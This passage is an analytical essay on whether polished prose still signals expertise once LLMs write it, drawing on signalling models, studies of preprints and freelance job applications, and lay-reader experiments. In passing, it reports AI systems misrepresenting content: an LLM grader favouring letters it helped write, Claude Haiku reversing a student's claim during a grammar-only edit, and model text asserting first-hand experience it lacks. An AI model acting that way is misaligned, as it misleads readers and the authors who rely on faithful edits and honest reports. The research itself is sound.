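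The bar can rise only if readers can tell good writing from extremely good writing. The lawyer reading about the new training method probably can't. She might notice that one post is longer or has more references, but a model will supply both. Her situation seems closer to Vaccari's outcome, in which everyone sends the same letter, than to the one in which the best authors stand out.

Specialists can demand more ambitious work, but reviewers then have more to check. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) models a journal editor who cannot observe researchers' quality directly and so demands more ambitious projects, which weaker researchers find harder to imitate. As research becomes easier to produce, the editor has to keep raising these demands, and reviewers have to check whatever the researchers add. Beyond a certain point in the model, the amount of knowledge that review establishes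 stops growing and may fall, even if the editor makes the best possible decisions. This would not happen if the editor could observe quality directly.

### What the reader can infer

Spence's groups separate perfectly in his example, whereas prose has only ever been a rough guide to expertise. Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, model the rougher case. An author writes a pitch, such as a cover letter or a business proposal, and a reader estimates the author's expertise from its quality:

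quality = effort + expertise + AI boost + noise

The sum includes expertise because experts find it easier to write a good pitch. The AI boost is how much AI improves a particular author's pitch, and it is zero when nobody has AI. Noise is everything else that makes a pitch better or worse. The reader sees only the sum. She knows whether authors have AI and how much the boost varies among them, but not how much any one author gained.

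Effort doesn't affect what readers learn from the quality of writing, because they can work out how much effort authors put in and subtract it. Authors work harder when readers give more weight to quality, but they all face the same incentive and so put in the same effort.

*Screening accuracy* is how close her estimate comes to the author's true expertise. Cowgill and colleagues measure the error as the squared distance between the two, averaged over all authors, and show that

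average error = (1 − ρ²) × variance of expertise

where ρ is the correlation between expertise and the quality of the text. ρ² is the share of the variation in expertise that the reader can infer from quality. If it is 1, she makes no errors. If it is 0, she can do no better than guess the average for everyone.

To find ρ², take the covariance between quality and expertise, square it, and divide by the variance of each. Write C for the covariance between expertise and the AI boost. Noise is unrelated to either, so

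- covariance of quality and expertise = var(expertise) + C
- variance of quality = var(expertise) + var(boost) + var(noise) + 2C

and therefore

ρ² = [var(expertise) + C]² ÷ (var(expertise) × [var(expertise) + var(boost) + var(noise) + 2C])

Cowgill and colleagues illustrate the result by setting the variance of the boost to 2 and every other variance to 1. The formula then simplifies to ρ² = (1 + C)² / (4 + 2C). Without AI, the boost terms drop out and ρ² is 1/2.

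| | Variance of quality | ρ² | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| AI, C = −1 | 2 | 0 | 1.00 |
| AI, C = −0.5 | 3 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| AI, C = 0 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| AI, C = 0.62 | 5.24 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| AI, C = 1 | 6 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

C is positive if AI improves experts' writing more than non-experts' writing, and negative if it does the opposite. Because the variance of expertise is 1, C also equals the extra improvement associated with one more unit of expertise. At −0.5, AI removes half of the advantage that expertise gave. At −1, it removes all of it, and readers can't infer anything about the writer's expertise from the text.

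The row for C = 0 is surprising because the error rises by half even though AI helps experts and non-experts equally on average. This happens because the boost varies between authors for reasons unrelated to expertise, perhaps because some are better at prompting, and the reader cannot separate the boost from the author's own knowledge. A boost of exactly the same size for everyone would do no harm, since the reader could subtract it. Cetemen and Ozdenoren assume that all workers can use AI equally well, which helps explain why the market in their model can still learn everyone's ability. They contrast this with earlier work by Frankel and Kartik, where people differ in their skill at manipulating a signal and the market learns less as a result.

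So experts have to gain considerably more than non-experts before AI improves the reader's estimates. With these variances, the break-even point is the positive solution of C² + C − 1 = 0, or about 0.62. The other solution is −1.62. Cowgill and colleagues explain that a very negative covariance would also help in principle, because experts would then write the worst texts, though they consider this unlikely. It is impossible with these variances, because a covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations in magnitude, which limits C to between −1.41 and 1.41. In general, a negative covariance could help only if the standard deviation of the boost were more than twice that of expertise.

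The complaint that AI makes all writing sound the same is also slightly different from this one. At C = −0.5 and C = 0, the quality of texts varies more than it did without AI, yet the reader learns less from that quality.

These errors are for a reader who knows that authors have AI and adjusts for it. Suppose she instead keeps giving each unit of quality a weight of one half, which was right before AI. At C = 0, her average error is at least 1.00, so she does no better than someone who guesses the average without reading the text. If AI also raises the average quality of texts by one unit, she overrates authors in general and her error reaches 1.25. Even at C = 1, where an informed reader's error falls to 0.33, hers is at least 0.50.

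### Which case fits technical prose

In experiments with pitches, Cowgill and colleagues estimated that the covariance was slightly below zero overall but above zero for authors from non-English-speaking countries. Their readers had worked in the relevant industries, so the results may differ for lay readers of technical prose.

There is good reason to expect a negative covariance for the lay reader. In the podcast conversation with Benzell and Fradkin, Cowgill suggests that experts may gain little because their letters are already so good that they have little room to improve, and that a test with more room might let experts pull ahead again. In technical prose, a specialist can still recognize many improvements, such as an extra control experiment or a neater proof. A lay reader can recognize far fewer, because to her the control experiment is one more paragraph of the sort that any author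 can now produce.

The main example of a positive covariance in Cowgill and colleagues' paper comes from art. The science communicator Cleo Abram, who has no training in art, and a professional artist each made pictures with and without the image generator DALL·E, and 3,000 people rated the results without knowing who had made which. AI improved both people's pictures, but it helped the artist much more, because the artist could ask for specific techniques and refer to art history. The example is convincing for pictures, which people can judge without being able to paint, but someone who doesn't know statistics can't see a statistical error. Because the covariance depends on quality as the reader perceives it, the same technical texts could have a positive covariance for a specialist and a negative one for the lawyer.

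The strongest counterargument is that some experts write badly. The epidemiologist in the German television debate knew the subject but argued awkwardly, and many researchers have to publish in a second language. An LLM might help such people convey what they know. Cowgill and colleagues' basic model leaves out part of this benefit because it treats noise as independent of the boost. In real prose, some of the noise comes from differences in writing skill, and AI gives the largest boost to people who write poorly. If AI only evened out writing skill, it would remove noise and the reader would learn more. In the extreme case where the boost exactly cancelled the noise, the reader would make no errors.

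But the reader would have to be able to see what was left once all the prose was equally smooth. A specialist would see the argument, but a lay reader would see the jargon, references and caveats, which language models also supply. For lay readers, a negative covariance therefore looks more likely than one above the break-even point, though this judgement about technical prose rests on evidence from other kinds of writing.

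The model also measures the writer's expertise, while a lay reader like the lawyer wants to know whether the claim is true. Expertise matters to an employer because the worker may have to manage without AI. But a non-expert's text can be sound if the LLM that wrote it is reliable on the subject. This largely removes the worry about an explanation of how vaccines work, but it helps little with the 40% cut in deceptive answers, because an LLM cannot supply the true result of an experiment that nobody has run.

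### More unsound texts

The likelihood ratio is easier to use than the covariance for judging whether the claim itself is sound. In an invented set of 1,000 technical texts, 300 are sound. Before LLMs, 80% of the sound texts and 20% of the unsound ones are polished. LLMs raise these shares to 95% and 85%. The number of unsound texts then doubles because they have become so easy to write.

| | Sound and polished | Unsound and polished | Chance that a polished text is sound |
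|---|---|---|---|
| Before LLMs | 240 of 300 | 140 of 700 | 0.63 |
| Polish becomes cheap | 285 of 300 | 595 of 700 | 0.32 |
| Unsound texts also double | 285 of 300 | 1,190 of 1,400 | 0.19 |

The likelihood ratio for polish falls from 4 to about 1.1. In the last row, 18% of all texts are sound, and noticing that a text is polished raises the probability that it is sound by less than two percentage points. Doubling the number of unsound texts, without changing the shares of sound and unsound texts that are polished, would have lowered the probability that a polished text is sound only from 0.63 to 0.46. In this example, easier polishing lowers that probability more than the larger number of unsound texts does.

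A lack of polish is still a warning sign. It was four times as common among unsound texts as among sound ones before LLMs, and it is still three times as common now. But readers can seldom use it, because only 120 of the 1,000 texts are now unpolished, compared with 620 before. The example assumes that authors of sound work adopt AI at least as readily as other authors. If many of them refused, polish could become a sign of unsound work.

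Achim collects figures showing that research submissions have grown. Submissions to Elsevier rose by about 20% in 2025, to more than 4.2 million, and those to Springer Nature by more than 30%, to 3.1 million. arXiv, which has no peer review, received 284,486 papers, 14.3% more than in 2024. By comparison, the number of scientific publications grew by roughly 4 to 6% a year for much of the twentieth century. These counts include both sound and unsound work, so they cannot show whether the unsound share has risen.

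The share of bad papers will probably rise because writing makes up more of the work that goes into them. Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, models authors who do independent work before they write and authors who adopt an AI's answer. Suppose the independent work takes ten weeks and writing takes two. If AI cuts the writing to a day, or 0.2 weeks, a careful paper takes 10.2 weeks instead of 12, and a copied one takes 0.2 weeks instead of 2. In Kuhle's model, output is inversely proportional to the time each paper takes, so careful authors would write 18% more papers and the others would write ten times as many. The copied papers may be correct, but they add nothing to the AI's answer.

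The extra volume of AI-written books may hurt authors who don't use AI. According to *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026), average revenue per book fell even among books in which the researchers detected no AI text. A decline in the whole market could also explain this, but the pattern reversed in fantasy, supernatural fiction and horror, the genre that AI reached latest and least. The comparison is only a correlation, and sales measure what readers buy rather than the quality of the books.

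### What readers still open

Readers have to decide what to read before they can judge it. In *How will Generative AI impact Communication?* (2024), Joshua Gans gives a simple condition. Let p be the chance that a message is valuable, v its worth to the reader if it is, and c the cost of taking it in. A message without value is worth nothing. She reads it only if

p × v ≥ c

Suppose any text takes the lawyer 15 minutes to read, and a sound one is worth 40 minutes of her time. She should read a text only if its chance of being sound is at least 15 ÷ 40, or 0.375. In the invented set of texts, a random text has a 0.30 chance, so she should skip it. Before LLMs, a polished text had a 0.63 chance, so it was worth reading. After LLMs, its chance is 0.32, so she stops reading polished texts too. On these numbers she is right to stop, but she now misses every sound text, even though their authors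 are as good as before.

AI can also make a text quicker to read. If a clearer version takes the reader 12 minutes, she needs only a 0.30 chance that it is sound, so she will start opening polished texts again. Once the number of unsound texts has doubled, that chance is 0.19, and she won't open polished texts even if they take only 12 minutes to read.

Gans analyzes these two effects separately. When senders can put in work to make their messages easier to absorb, AI reduces the work needed and more messages get through. Readers gain at first but can lose later, because the work used to keep out senders who had little to say. When readers instead look for signs of the effort behind a message, AI makes those signs harder to read and fewer messages get through. Both effects apply to polish in technical writing, which helps readers follow the argument and used to suggest that somebody had taken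 trouble over it.

A false claim can harm readers who use it, as well as waste their time. Kuhle's model includes that harm, and lets readers check a paper, trust it unchecked or ignore it. An author's reputation is the probability that a paper by that author is correct. Suppose a reader gains 1 from using a correct result and loses 2 from using a wrong one. If checking a paper takes effort worth 0.2, readers ignore authors with reputations below 0.2, trust those at 0.9 or above, and check everyone in between. If the effort is worth 0.5, they check only those between 0.5 and 0.75. If it is worth two-thirds, they check nobody, trust every author with a reputation of at least two-thirds, and ignore the rest.

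As writing gets easier, more papers compete for the same amount of attention, and readers give up more by checking any one of them. This pushes readers towards that last case, where they skip unknown authors and read well-known ones without checking their claims. Lay readers who can't check anything are already there. The trend reverses if AI reduces the attention needed to check a paper faster than it reduces the effort needed to write one.

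Asking an AI to summarise the literature avoids the shortage of attention, but the summary can repeat a mistake that many papers copied from an AI. Kuhle supposes that the summary reports the majority view, that careful papers are each right 80% of the time, independently of one another, and that all the other papers copy the same AI's answer. When that AI is wrong, only careful papers can be right. Correct papers then form a majority only if 0.8 times the careful papers' share of the literature exceeds one half, which requires a share above 62.5%. If more than 37.5% of papers copy the AI, the summary repeats the AI's mistakes to everyone who asks.

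Authors may also respond to what readers do. *An attention economy model of co-evolution between content quality and audience selectivity* (2026) describes how both adapt over time. In the model, good work takes producers more effort, and being selective takes readers effort. If telling good from bad takes too much effort, readers stop being selective and producers lose their reason to take trouble. Poor content and indiscriminate reading then come to dominate, even if there was plenty of good work at the start.

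## Does good writing still indicate good work? The measurements

Signalling models can show when prose should become less informative as writing gets easier to produce, but not how much less informative it has become. To measure that, researchers need texts whose quality they can judge by something other than the prose. Scientific publishing and hiring provide such texts, because reviewers score papers and employers rate finished jobs. But the readers in these settings are specialists or employers, so the evidence on lay readers comes from a few small experiments.

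### Scientific papers

*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. They were posted to arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN between January 2018 and June 2024.

Authors rarely say whether they used an LLM, so the team had to infer it. They took abstracts from before 2023, had GPT-3.5 rewrite them, and compared how often each word appeared in the originals and the rewrites. If the words in a later abstract were close enough to those in the rewrites, the team classed the paper as LLM-assisted.

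They then scored the writing's complexity with a standard readability formula based on sentence length and syllables per word, where a higher score meant harder text. As a stand-in for quality, they checked whether each preprint posted since 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024.

Among papers without signs of LLM use, those with more complex writing were more likely to be published, but among LLM-assisted papers, they were less likely to be. Both patterns held in all three archives, and LLM-assisted papers also had more complex writing on average. The same reversal appeared when the team measured syllables per word, a type of clause that LLMs favour, or promotional language.

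Publication by June 2024 is a crude measure of quality, since a good paper posted that spring had only a few months to get through review. Kusumegi and colleagues adjusted for the month and the field. They also ran a better check on the 7,243 papers submitted to ICLR 2024, a leading machine-learning conference that publishes reviews of rejected papers as well as accepted ones. The reviewers' scores showed the same reversal.

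A reader who knew which papers were LLM-assisted could still learn from complex prose, by treating it as a warning in those papers and a good sign in the others. But readers usually don't know, so they see a mixture in which the two signals partly cancel. Complex prose can therefore stop being informative even if its use still varies widely between papers.

Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge that their study cannot show that LLMs caused the reversal. Weaker researchers may rely more on LLMs, in which case the complexity of the writing would partly reflect how much of the paper the LLM wrote. Reviewers may also have recognised the LLM style and given papers lower scores because they disliked it.

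Another problem is that the detection method uses only abstracts and almost certainly misses authors who heavily edit LLM output. If those authors are also the more careful researchers, the LLM-assisted group overrepresents careless ones, and the reversal describes careless LLM use better than LLM use in general.

In Kusumegi and colleagues' data, expert reviewers gave lower scores to papers with complex LLM prose. This suggests that the prose often failed to hide weak work, although they write that it "often disguises weak scientific contributions". The study is good evidence that complex prose has become a worse sign of quality, but it doesn't measure how often lay readers misjudge such papers.

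### Job applications

On Freelancer.com, employers post small jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a short written proposal. The economist Anaïs Galdin says in the Tuck School of Business's *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* that employers there receive around 60 applications within a few minutes, so any information beyond the price is valuable.

Galdin and Silbert studied 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs between January 2021 and July 2024. They used an LLM to grade proposals from 0 to 18, mainly on how specifically each one addressed the job. They used click records to measure how long workers took between opening a job post and applying, which averaged about a minute and a half before ChatGPT.

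| | Before ChatGPT | March to July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average tailoring score | 5.2 | 7.5 overall, 11.9 with the platform's AI writing tool |
| Price cut that helps an applicant as much as one standard deviation more tailoring | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Change in the chance that a hired worker finishes with a five-star rating, per extra point of tailoring | +1.7 percentage points | About 0 |
| Link between time spent and tailoring | Positive | Positive without the tool, negative with it |

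The five-star ratings are the most direct evidence, because they show whether the proposal predicted the quality of the work. Before ChatGPT, a more tailored proposal predicted a better rating. By 2024, any such link was too weak to detect among the 1,659 hired workers in the later sample. The time a worker spent on the proposal still predicted good ratings almost as well as before, but employers could no longer identify the careful workers from the text.

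The prices employers would pay show how much they relied on tailoring. Galdin and Silbert write in their abstract that employers would pay considerably more for tailored applications before LLMs "but not after". By their estimates, though, the premium fell by only 42%, or by 58% if the comparison also accounts for which applicants used the platform's tool. Employers seem to have kept giving some weight to tailoring after it stopped predicting how well the job would go.

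These ratings exist only for people who were hired, so they are an imperfect measure of all applicants. An employer who hires someone despite a poor proposal probably has another reason to trust them. Galdin and Silbert think this makes the links in their data look weaker than they are.

By contrast, the 19% fall in hiring of the most able fifth of workers is simulated, not observed. It comes from Galdin and Silbert's model of a market where employers can't learn about workers' ability from their proposals. Employers in the model have little else to judge by, because the other things they can see about workers, such as reputation, account for only about 3% of the variation in ability.

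Even so, employers in the simulation end up no worse off overall, because they hire less able people but pay lower wages. Someone who believes an unsound medical claim gets no similar benefit to make up for the error.

An LLM did the grading in this study, and LLMs may favour text that other LLMs wrote. Cui and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring how much the keywords in a cover letter overlapped with those in the job post. They examined 5.5 million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs on the same platform from January to September 2023. The platform had introduced its AI writing tool in April, and workers used it for about 17% of letters after that.

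The coefficient linking tailoring to callbacks, in which an employer contacts an applicant for a private conversation, fell from 0.0485 to 0.0240, or by 51%. The one for job offers fell by 79%. Both coefficients measure how employers responded to tailoring, not how good the workers were. In one version of their abstract, Cui and colleagues say only that the drop in the callback coefficient is "consistent with" a loss of information in cover letters. The argument also needs a measure of worker quality, which Galdin and Silbert's five-star ratings provide.

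Some of Cui and colleagues' other results point to a smaller effect. They found no change in overall rates of interviewing, hiring or job completion after the tool arrived. If employers had started choosing much worse workers, more jobs should have gone unfinished. They call this result preliminary. Employers also relied only slightly more on other evidence. Workers' review scores became 5% better at predicting callbacks and no better at predicting offers.

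### What the model could not write

Field experiments can separate the effect of an LLM from the kind of person who chooses to use one. In *Labor Market Signals*, Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues had 137 students at two Dutch universities write cover letters for entry-level jobs at Philips, PwC, Rabobank or VodafoneZiggo. The researchers gave a random group access to ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and blocked it for the rest. Two recruiters from the company graded each letter without knowing about the experiment.

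Recruiters rated the letters from the ChatGPT group 0.22 standard deviations higher on average, though the evidence is weak (significant only at the 10% level). The gain was larger among the weakest letters, at about 0.32 standard deviations. Letters from the ChatGPT group had over a third fewer language errors but were harder to read because they used longer words.

Yet recruiters were not detectably more willing to interview these students. ChatGPT had mostly improved the letters' openings and closings, while the recruiters' interest depended on how clear the letter was and why the applicant wanted the job. Nearly three-quarters of the students asked ChatGPT for help explaining why they wanted the job, but their explanations did not measurably improve. Presumably GPT-3.5 could add little because only the students knew their reasons.

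Abbas Nejad and colleagues infer from the narrower spread in quality that LLMs make cover letters less informative. They had the students' university grades and the recruiters' ratings of their CVs, but no measure of how well anyone later did the job. Their data fit at least as well with experienced recruiters ignoring the parts that ChatGPT improved. With 137 students, the experiment could also have missed a modest effect on interviews.

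In a second experiment, 401 recruiters read some of the same letters and could not tell which students had used ChatGPT. When the researchers told them, the recruiters rated the best unassisted letters more highly and were more willing to interview their writers. So unassisted prose still had some value as a signal, at least for strong writers, but only if the reader knew it was unassisted.

The experiment also supports the worry about LLM graders. When grading the letters, ChatGPT gave higher scores to the ones it had helped with, although the researchers hadn't told it which ones those were.

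### Pitches from experts and non-experts

In spring and summer 2023, Cowgill and colleagues had 343 people write pitches for jobs or start-ups, both in a field where they had worked and in one where they had not, so the researchers knew which pitches came from experts. Participants wrote each pitch alone and then revised it with ChatGPT. 801 readers with experience in the field estimated how likely it was that each writer had worked in it. The readers knew which pitches had involved ChatGPT.

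Cowgill and colleagues report that access to ChatGPT raised readers' errors by 4 to 9%. The 4% is a rise in readers' uncertainty, calculated from the probabilities they gave. The 9% is based on the logarithm of the squared error, which gives extra weight to changes among the most accurate estimates. The squared error itself rose only from 0.30 to 0.31, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

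These measures disagree because, with ChatGPT, readers became less sure of their estimates but hardly more wrong. Across the full set of answers, the share of estimates that were confidently right fell from 22% to 19%, and the share that were confidently wrong fell from 17% to 16%.

The readers also had little accuracy to lose, because a short pitch was a poor guide to expertise even without ChatGPT. Half of the writers were experts, so answering "50%" every time would have given a squared error of 0.25, which is lower than the readers' error on pitches written without ChatGPT. Across all the pitches, readers put the probability that the writer was an expert at about 47% on average for experts and 43% for non-experts.

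On Freelancer.com, by contrast, tailoring was a useful sign of ability before ChatGPT, with a correlation of 0.55 in Galdin and Silbert's model. How much information readers lose to LLMs therefore depends heavily on how informative the writing was before.

Readers in the experiment were willing to pay 6 to 9% more, or a little over $2 per pitch, for costlier evidence, such as a background check on a job applicant or market research on a start-up idea. They rated the ChatGPT pitches as better written, but put the average chance that the writer was an expert at 45% with or without ChatGPT. Most readers of a blog post or report have to guess whether an LLM helped, and they might not discount good prose as accurately.

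### Authors who write in a second language

The main evidence against a general loss of information comes from the same experiment. ChatGPT raised error, measured on a logarithmic scale, by the equivalent of about 19% for writers from English-speaking countries and lowered it by about 16% for writers from other countries.

Cowgill and colleagues suggest that expertise can make up for weak English when people use ChatGPT. Someone who has spent a career in education can guide it with the names of relevant software, while an outsider with equally weak English has less knowledge to guide it with. Consistent with this, experts from non-English-speaking countries changed their pitches more after getting ChatGPT than non-experts from those countries did.

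The gain is promising but uncertain. The difference between the two groups of countries is clear on the logarithmic measure, but a rough calculation from the published standard errors suggests that the second group's improvement is barely distinguishable from zero. Readers' uncertainty about these writers did not fall. Under Cowgill and colleagues' model, if ChatGPT helped experts more in this group, the group's average pitch rating should also have risen more, but it rose less.

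Kusumegi and colleagues found that LLMs also help second-language authors publish more. After adopting an LLM, researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions posted 43% more papers on arXiv than similar researchers who hadn't, and about 89% more on bioRxiv and SSRN. For researchers with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries, the increases ranged from 24% to 46%. Names are only a rough guide to first language, and authors may adopt an LLM when they have more to write. But the pattern is what we would expect if writing in English had been holding good researchers back.

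Fixing the English removes a bias against authors who write awkwardly, but it helps a specialist more than a lay reader. The lawyer would stop distrusting sound papers for their awkward English, but would be no better at spotting fluent papers that are unsound. Kusumegi and colleagues also worry that reviewers will judge papers by their authors' pedigree and institution instead, which would undo part of the gain for authors outside well-known universities.

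### How well lay readers tell right from wrong

The data on papers and applications stop in mid-2024, and the experiments with cover letters and pitches used ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024. Newer models may weaken these signals further, for example by asking an applicant why they want the job and writing a convincing answer. Or they could make polished text more reliable, if they do the analysis correctly as well as write it up. Kusumegi and colleagues say later models could strengthen, alter or reverse their findings.

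None of these studies asked lay readers whether a technical claim was true. Collins and colleagues argue that citizens mistake fluency for expertise, but they tested how LLMs answered a question about detecting gravitational waves and did not test readers. Miletić and Falk asked which of two passages seemed more trustworthy, but did not ask which one deserved trust.

To test whether lay readers are worse at telling sound technical articles from unsound ones when an LLM wrote them, researchers could give readers articles that specialists had already judged. Both the sound and the unsound articles would include some written by people and some by LLMs. A brief literature search in December 2026 found no such study.

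The closest study is *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, by Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026). They gave each of 125 high-school graduates eight problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem, which is roughly the lawyer's position. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from 2025, had answered every problem, and four of the eight answers were wrong.

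Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned 25 cents each time they were right. Each person saw one of five kinds of explanation. The figures for wrong answers in this table can be calculated from the other two columns.

| What participants saw | Right answers they accepted | Wrong answers they accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 60.9% | 53.3% | 53.8% |
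| The answer and a summary of the model's reasoning | 64.6% | 52.2% | 56.2% |
| The answer and an argument that it was right | 75.0% | 58.4% | 58.3% |
| The answer and the model's full reasoning | 76.0% | 55.2% | 60.4% |
| The answer and arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Guessing would give 50% correct judgements, so none of the explanations helped much. A participant's acceptance of an answer had a likelihood ratio of 1.1 when they saw the answer alone and 1.4 when they saw arguments on both sides. Even in the best case, acceptance would raise the chance that an answer was correct from 50% to only 59%.

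Palod and colleagues call the one-sided explanations "persuasive but not informative". The argument for the answer was persuasive, since it made participants accept more answers, both right and wrong. But acceptance rose by 14 percentage points for right answers and by 5 for wrong ones, so the argument may have been slightly informative too. Each row is based on only about 200 judgements, which gives a standard error of around 3.5 points, so most of the differences in accuracy between the rows could be chance. The evidence that accuracy was low overall is much stronger than the evidence for the ranking of explanations.

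The experiment also cannot show that readers do worse than they used to, because it included no human-written explanations for comparison. Participants judged short exam answers that they knew came from an AI. Readers might trust an article under a person's name more, but they would also have more to examine, such as its author and the papers it cites.

Readers did better when they had evidence to compare with what the AI told them. *Show me the evidence* (2026) describes a fact-checking experiment in which participants received claims to check, an AI's verdict on each, how certain the AI was and, for some participants, an explanation. They could also read documents about each claim, and had to choose between using the verdict and doing more research.

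*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which appears to report the same experiment, found that participants followed the AI much more often when it was right than when it was wrong. Some said they caught its errors when its explanation did not match the documents.

The experiment used only eight claims, so the AI's mistakes may just have been easy to spot. Still, the contrast with the exam problems makes sense, because participants there could check the explanation only against their own knowledge, while the fact-checkers could compare it with a source.

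Experience with AI may also matter. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) found that written explanations seemed most convincing to people who had not used AI before, whether or not the AI was right. But experienced users were slightly more likely to keep a wrong first answer when the AI was right. They switched 47% of the time, compared with 51% for people without experience.

AI can also change how lay readers express their own judgements. *Diptych* (2026) tested a tool that helps music makers compare a track with a reference recording. After using it, people wrote longer judgements with more technical terms, such as "transients" and "compression", but experts did not agree with those judgements correspondingly more often. A reader would therefore see a trained listener's jargon in judgements that were no better grounded than the plainer ones they replaced.

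## Why claims that rest on the author's word lose value

Whether an LLM wrote a text can matter a great deal or not at all, depending on what the text claims. A comment under TsviBT's essay *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), on the online forum LessWrong, compares two imaginary posts. One gives a 2,000-digit number that disproves the Collatz conjecture, which says that if you keep halving even numbers, and tripling odd ones and adding 1, you always reach 1. The other collects first-person accounts of human rights abuses from interviews with Vietnam veterans in nursing homes. Readers can check that the number disproves the conjecture even if an LLM found it. But if an LLM made up the accounts, the post is worthless as evidence because there were no interviews.

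Most technical writing mixes both kinds of claim. The blog post about deceptive answers might link to the code and raw counts, which anyone with the skill can examine. It might also say "I ran this three times and saw the same drop", "in my experience the effect fades in long conversations" or "most researchers think the test is fair". These statements are *testimony*. A speaker offers them on their own authority, and others can question them and hold the speaker responsible for them. The claim about most researchers is also testimony unless the post cites a survey, because the reader has to trust that the author has read or talked to enough of them.

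Some testimony can be checked. For example, another team could repeat the three runs. A claim is *unverifiable* if neither the reader nor anyone she can consult has a practical way to check it.

### The argument from testimony

TsviBT's argument has four steps:

1. Readers care about the mind that produced a text, often more than about the words themselves.
2. As of 2025, LLM text does not have a mind of the right kind behind it.
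3. LLM text therefore can't do what a person's text does in communication.
4. So people should not share LLM text as if someone wrote it, and readers would be unwise to read it that way.

TsviBT argues that text does not "screen off" thought, meaning that reading the text doesn't make the thought behind it uninformative. If two people publish the same paragraph, one after running an experiment and the other without running anything, the paragraph's origin therefore still affects how much evidence it gives the reader. Suppose a careful experimenter would write "I saw the drop in all three runs" in 90% of cases where the drop was real and 5% where it wasn't. The sentence is then 18 times as likely if the drop was real, a likelihood ratio of 18. If someone asks an LLM for a convincing report, the sentence may be equally likely either way, which would make the ratio 1.

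Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, applies a similar test to what LLMs write about their own minds. Such a report is evidence only if, roughly, its words refer to the thing in question and that thing helped produce them. Models asked to write a diary from their own point of view often describe a human lifestyle. Their stock denial of being conscious was almost absent from the text they were first trained on but common in the example dialogues developers used later. When a model writes "in my experience" in a technical post, the phrase may likewise not describe any real experience.

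TsviBT also thinks that asserting something obliges people to believe it for good reasons, answer follow-up questions and accept a loss of reputation if they turn out to be wrong. Readers can then keep track of who is reliable about what, and trace a claim to the person who first made it. Tracing also shows when several apparently separate sources all rely on one, as with the five newsletters that copied one blog post.

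LLM text makes it difficult to trace a claim to the person who made it. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) predicts that training should preserve broad patterns in what people say more consistently than who said it or what counts against it. If that is right, a model's statement that "most researchers think" something could be roughly accurate without identifying any researcher the reader could ask.

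The second step is the most disputed. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) defend a strong form of it in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*. They describe text generation as a random walk through a network of possible words, and conclude that LLMs complete patterns and do not form beliefs or models of the world. This conclusion doesn't follow, because a random walk only describes how an LLM picks each word from a set of probabilities. It doesn't describe how the LLM calculates those probabilities, which might well involve a model of the world.

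TsviBT claims, more narrowly, that LLMs may have the mental states needed for grammar or for knowing that Baghdad is the capital of Iraq, but lack the deeper processes people use to form new concepts. Commenters objected that GPT-5 had written code and corrected its own mistakes while working on a scientific task, which looks like investigation. TsviBT limited this premise to models as of 2025, and models have improved a great deal since then, so it is the part of the argument most likely to become outdated.

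Philosophers usually exclude machines from testimony, however well the machines perform, because they assume that a testifier must have intentions, be open to judgement as rational and responsible, and be capable of betraying someone's trust (Freiman 2024, *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*). But people can learn from a machine that meets none of these conditions. For example, a driver can reasonably believe a navigation system's report that a road is closed. The philosopher Elizabeth Fricker calls recorded station announcements "fake testimony", but agrees that finding out they are automated need not undermine a passenger's reason to believe them.

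This supports an objection to the third step, which is that readers can judge a text by how well it matches the world. A proof that a computer has checked is correct whoever wrote it, and a model that has often forecast something accurately deserves some trust when it forecasts the same thing again. The objection is right about the Collatz number, so TsviBT's conclusion is too general. It is much weaker for the veterans' accounts, because most readers can check those only by relying on someone who was there.

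If an AI agent carried out the three runs, it could report the result truthfully, and its logs would be evidence. But an author who then publishes "I saw the drop" is claiming to have watched something that only the agent recorded. If nobody carried out the runs, the sentence isn't based on any experiment.

### When the author did not choose the words

A weaker version of the argument doesn't need the second step. LessWrong's administrators, explaining a rule about LLM text, write that it is enough that "someone else produced the text". Readers take a text under a person's name as a guide to what that person believes. If a reader asks why the author is so confident of a claim, the author may reread the sentence and find that they aren't confident of it. TsviBT also accepts this version, saying that even if LLMs have minds, their text is not the user's testimony.

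LLMs change what authors say, even when asked for small edits. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had three LLMs revise 86 student essays from 2021 on self-driving cars. One student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and concluded that perhaps America was not ready for the cars. Claude Haiku, asked only to fix the grammar, wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". This reversed the student's claim, so the conclusion no longer followed, but Haiku kept it and dropped the "perhaps".

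That is a single example, and the measure of change across all the essays is less clear. Abdulhai and colleagues converted each essay into a list of numbers meant to represent its meaning, and found that LLM revisions changed these numbers more than the students' own revisions did. The numbers probably also reflect style, so a large change does not always mean that the essay makes a new claim.

When asked for minimal edits, the models cut pronouns by 31 to 56%, while students' own revisions typically changed the share of any part of speech by less than 5%. In a separate experiment, people who relied heavily on an LLM to write an essay about money and happiness cited expert opinion and statistics more often, and personal experience less often, than people who wrote alone. The heavy users had chosen to rely on the LLM, so they may have had less to say in the first place. But if polishing has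 the same effect on technical writing, it could replace "I saw this" with "experts say this", and readers would lose the only first-hand account.

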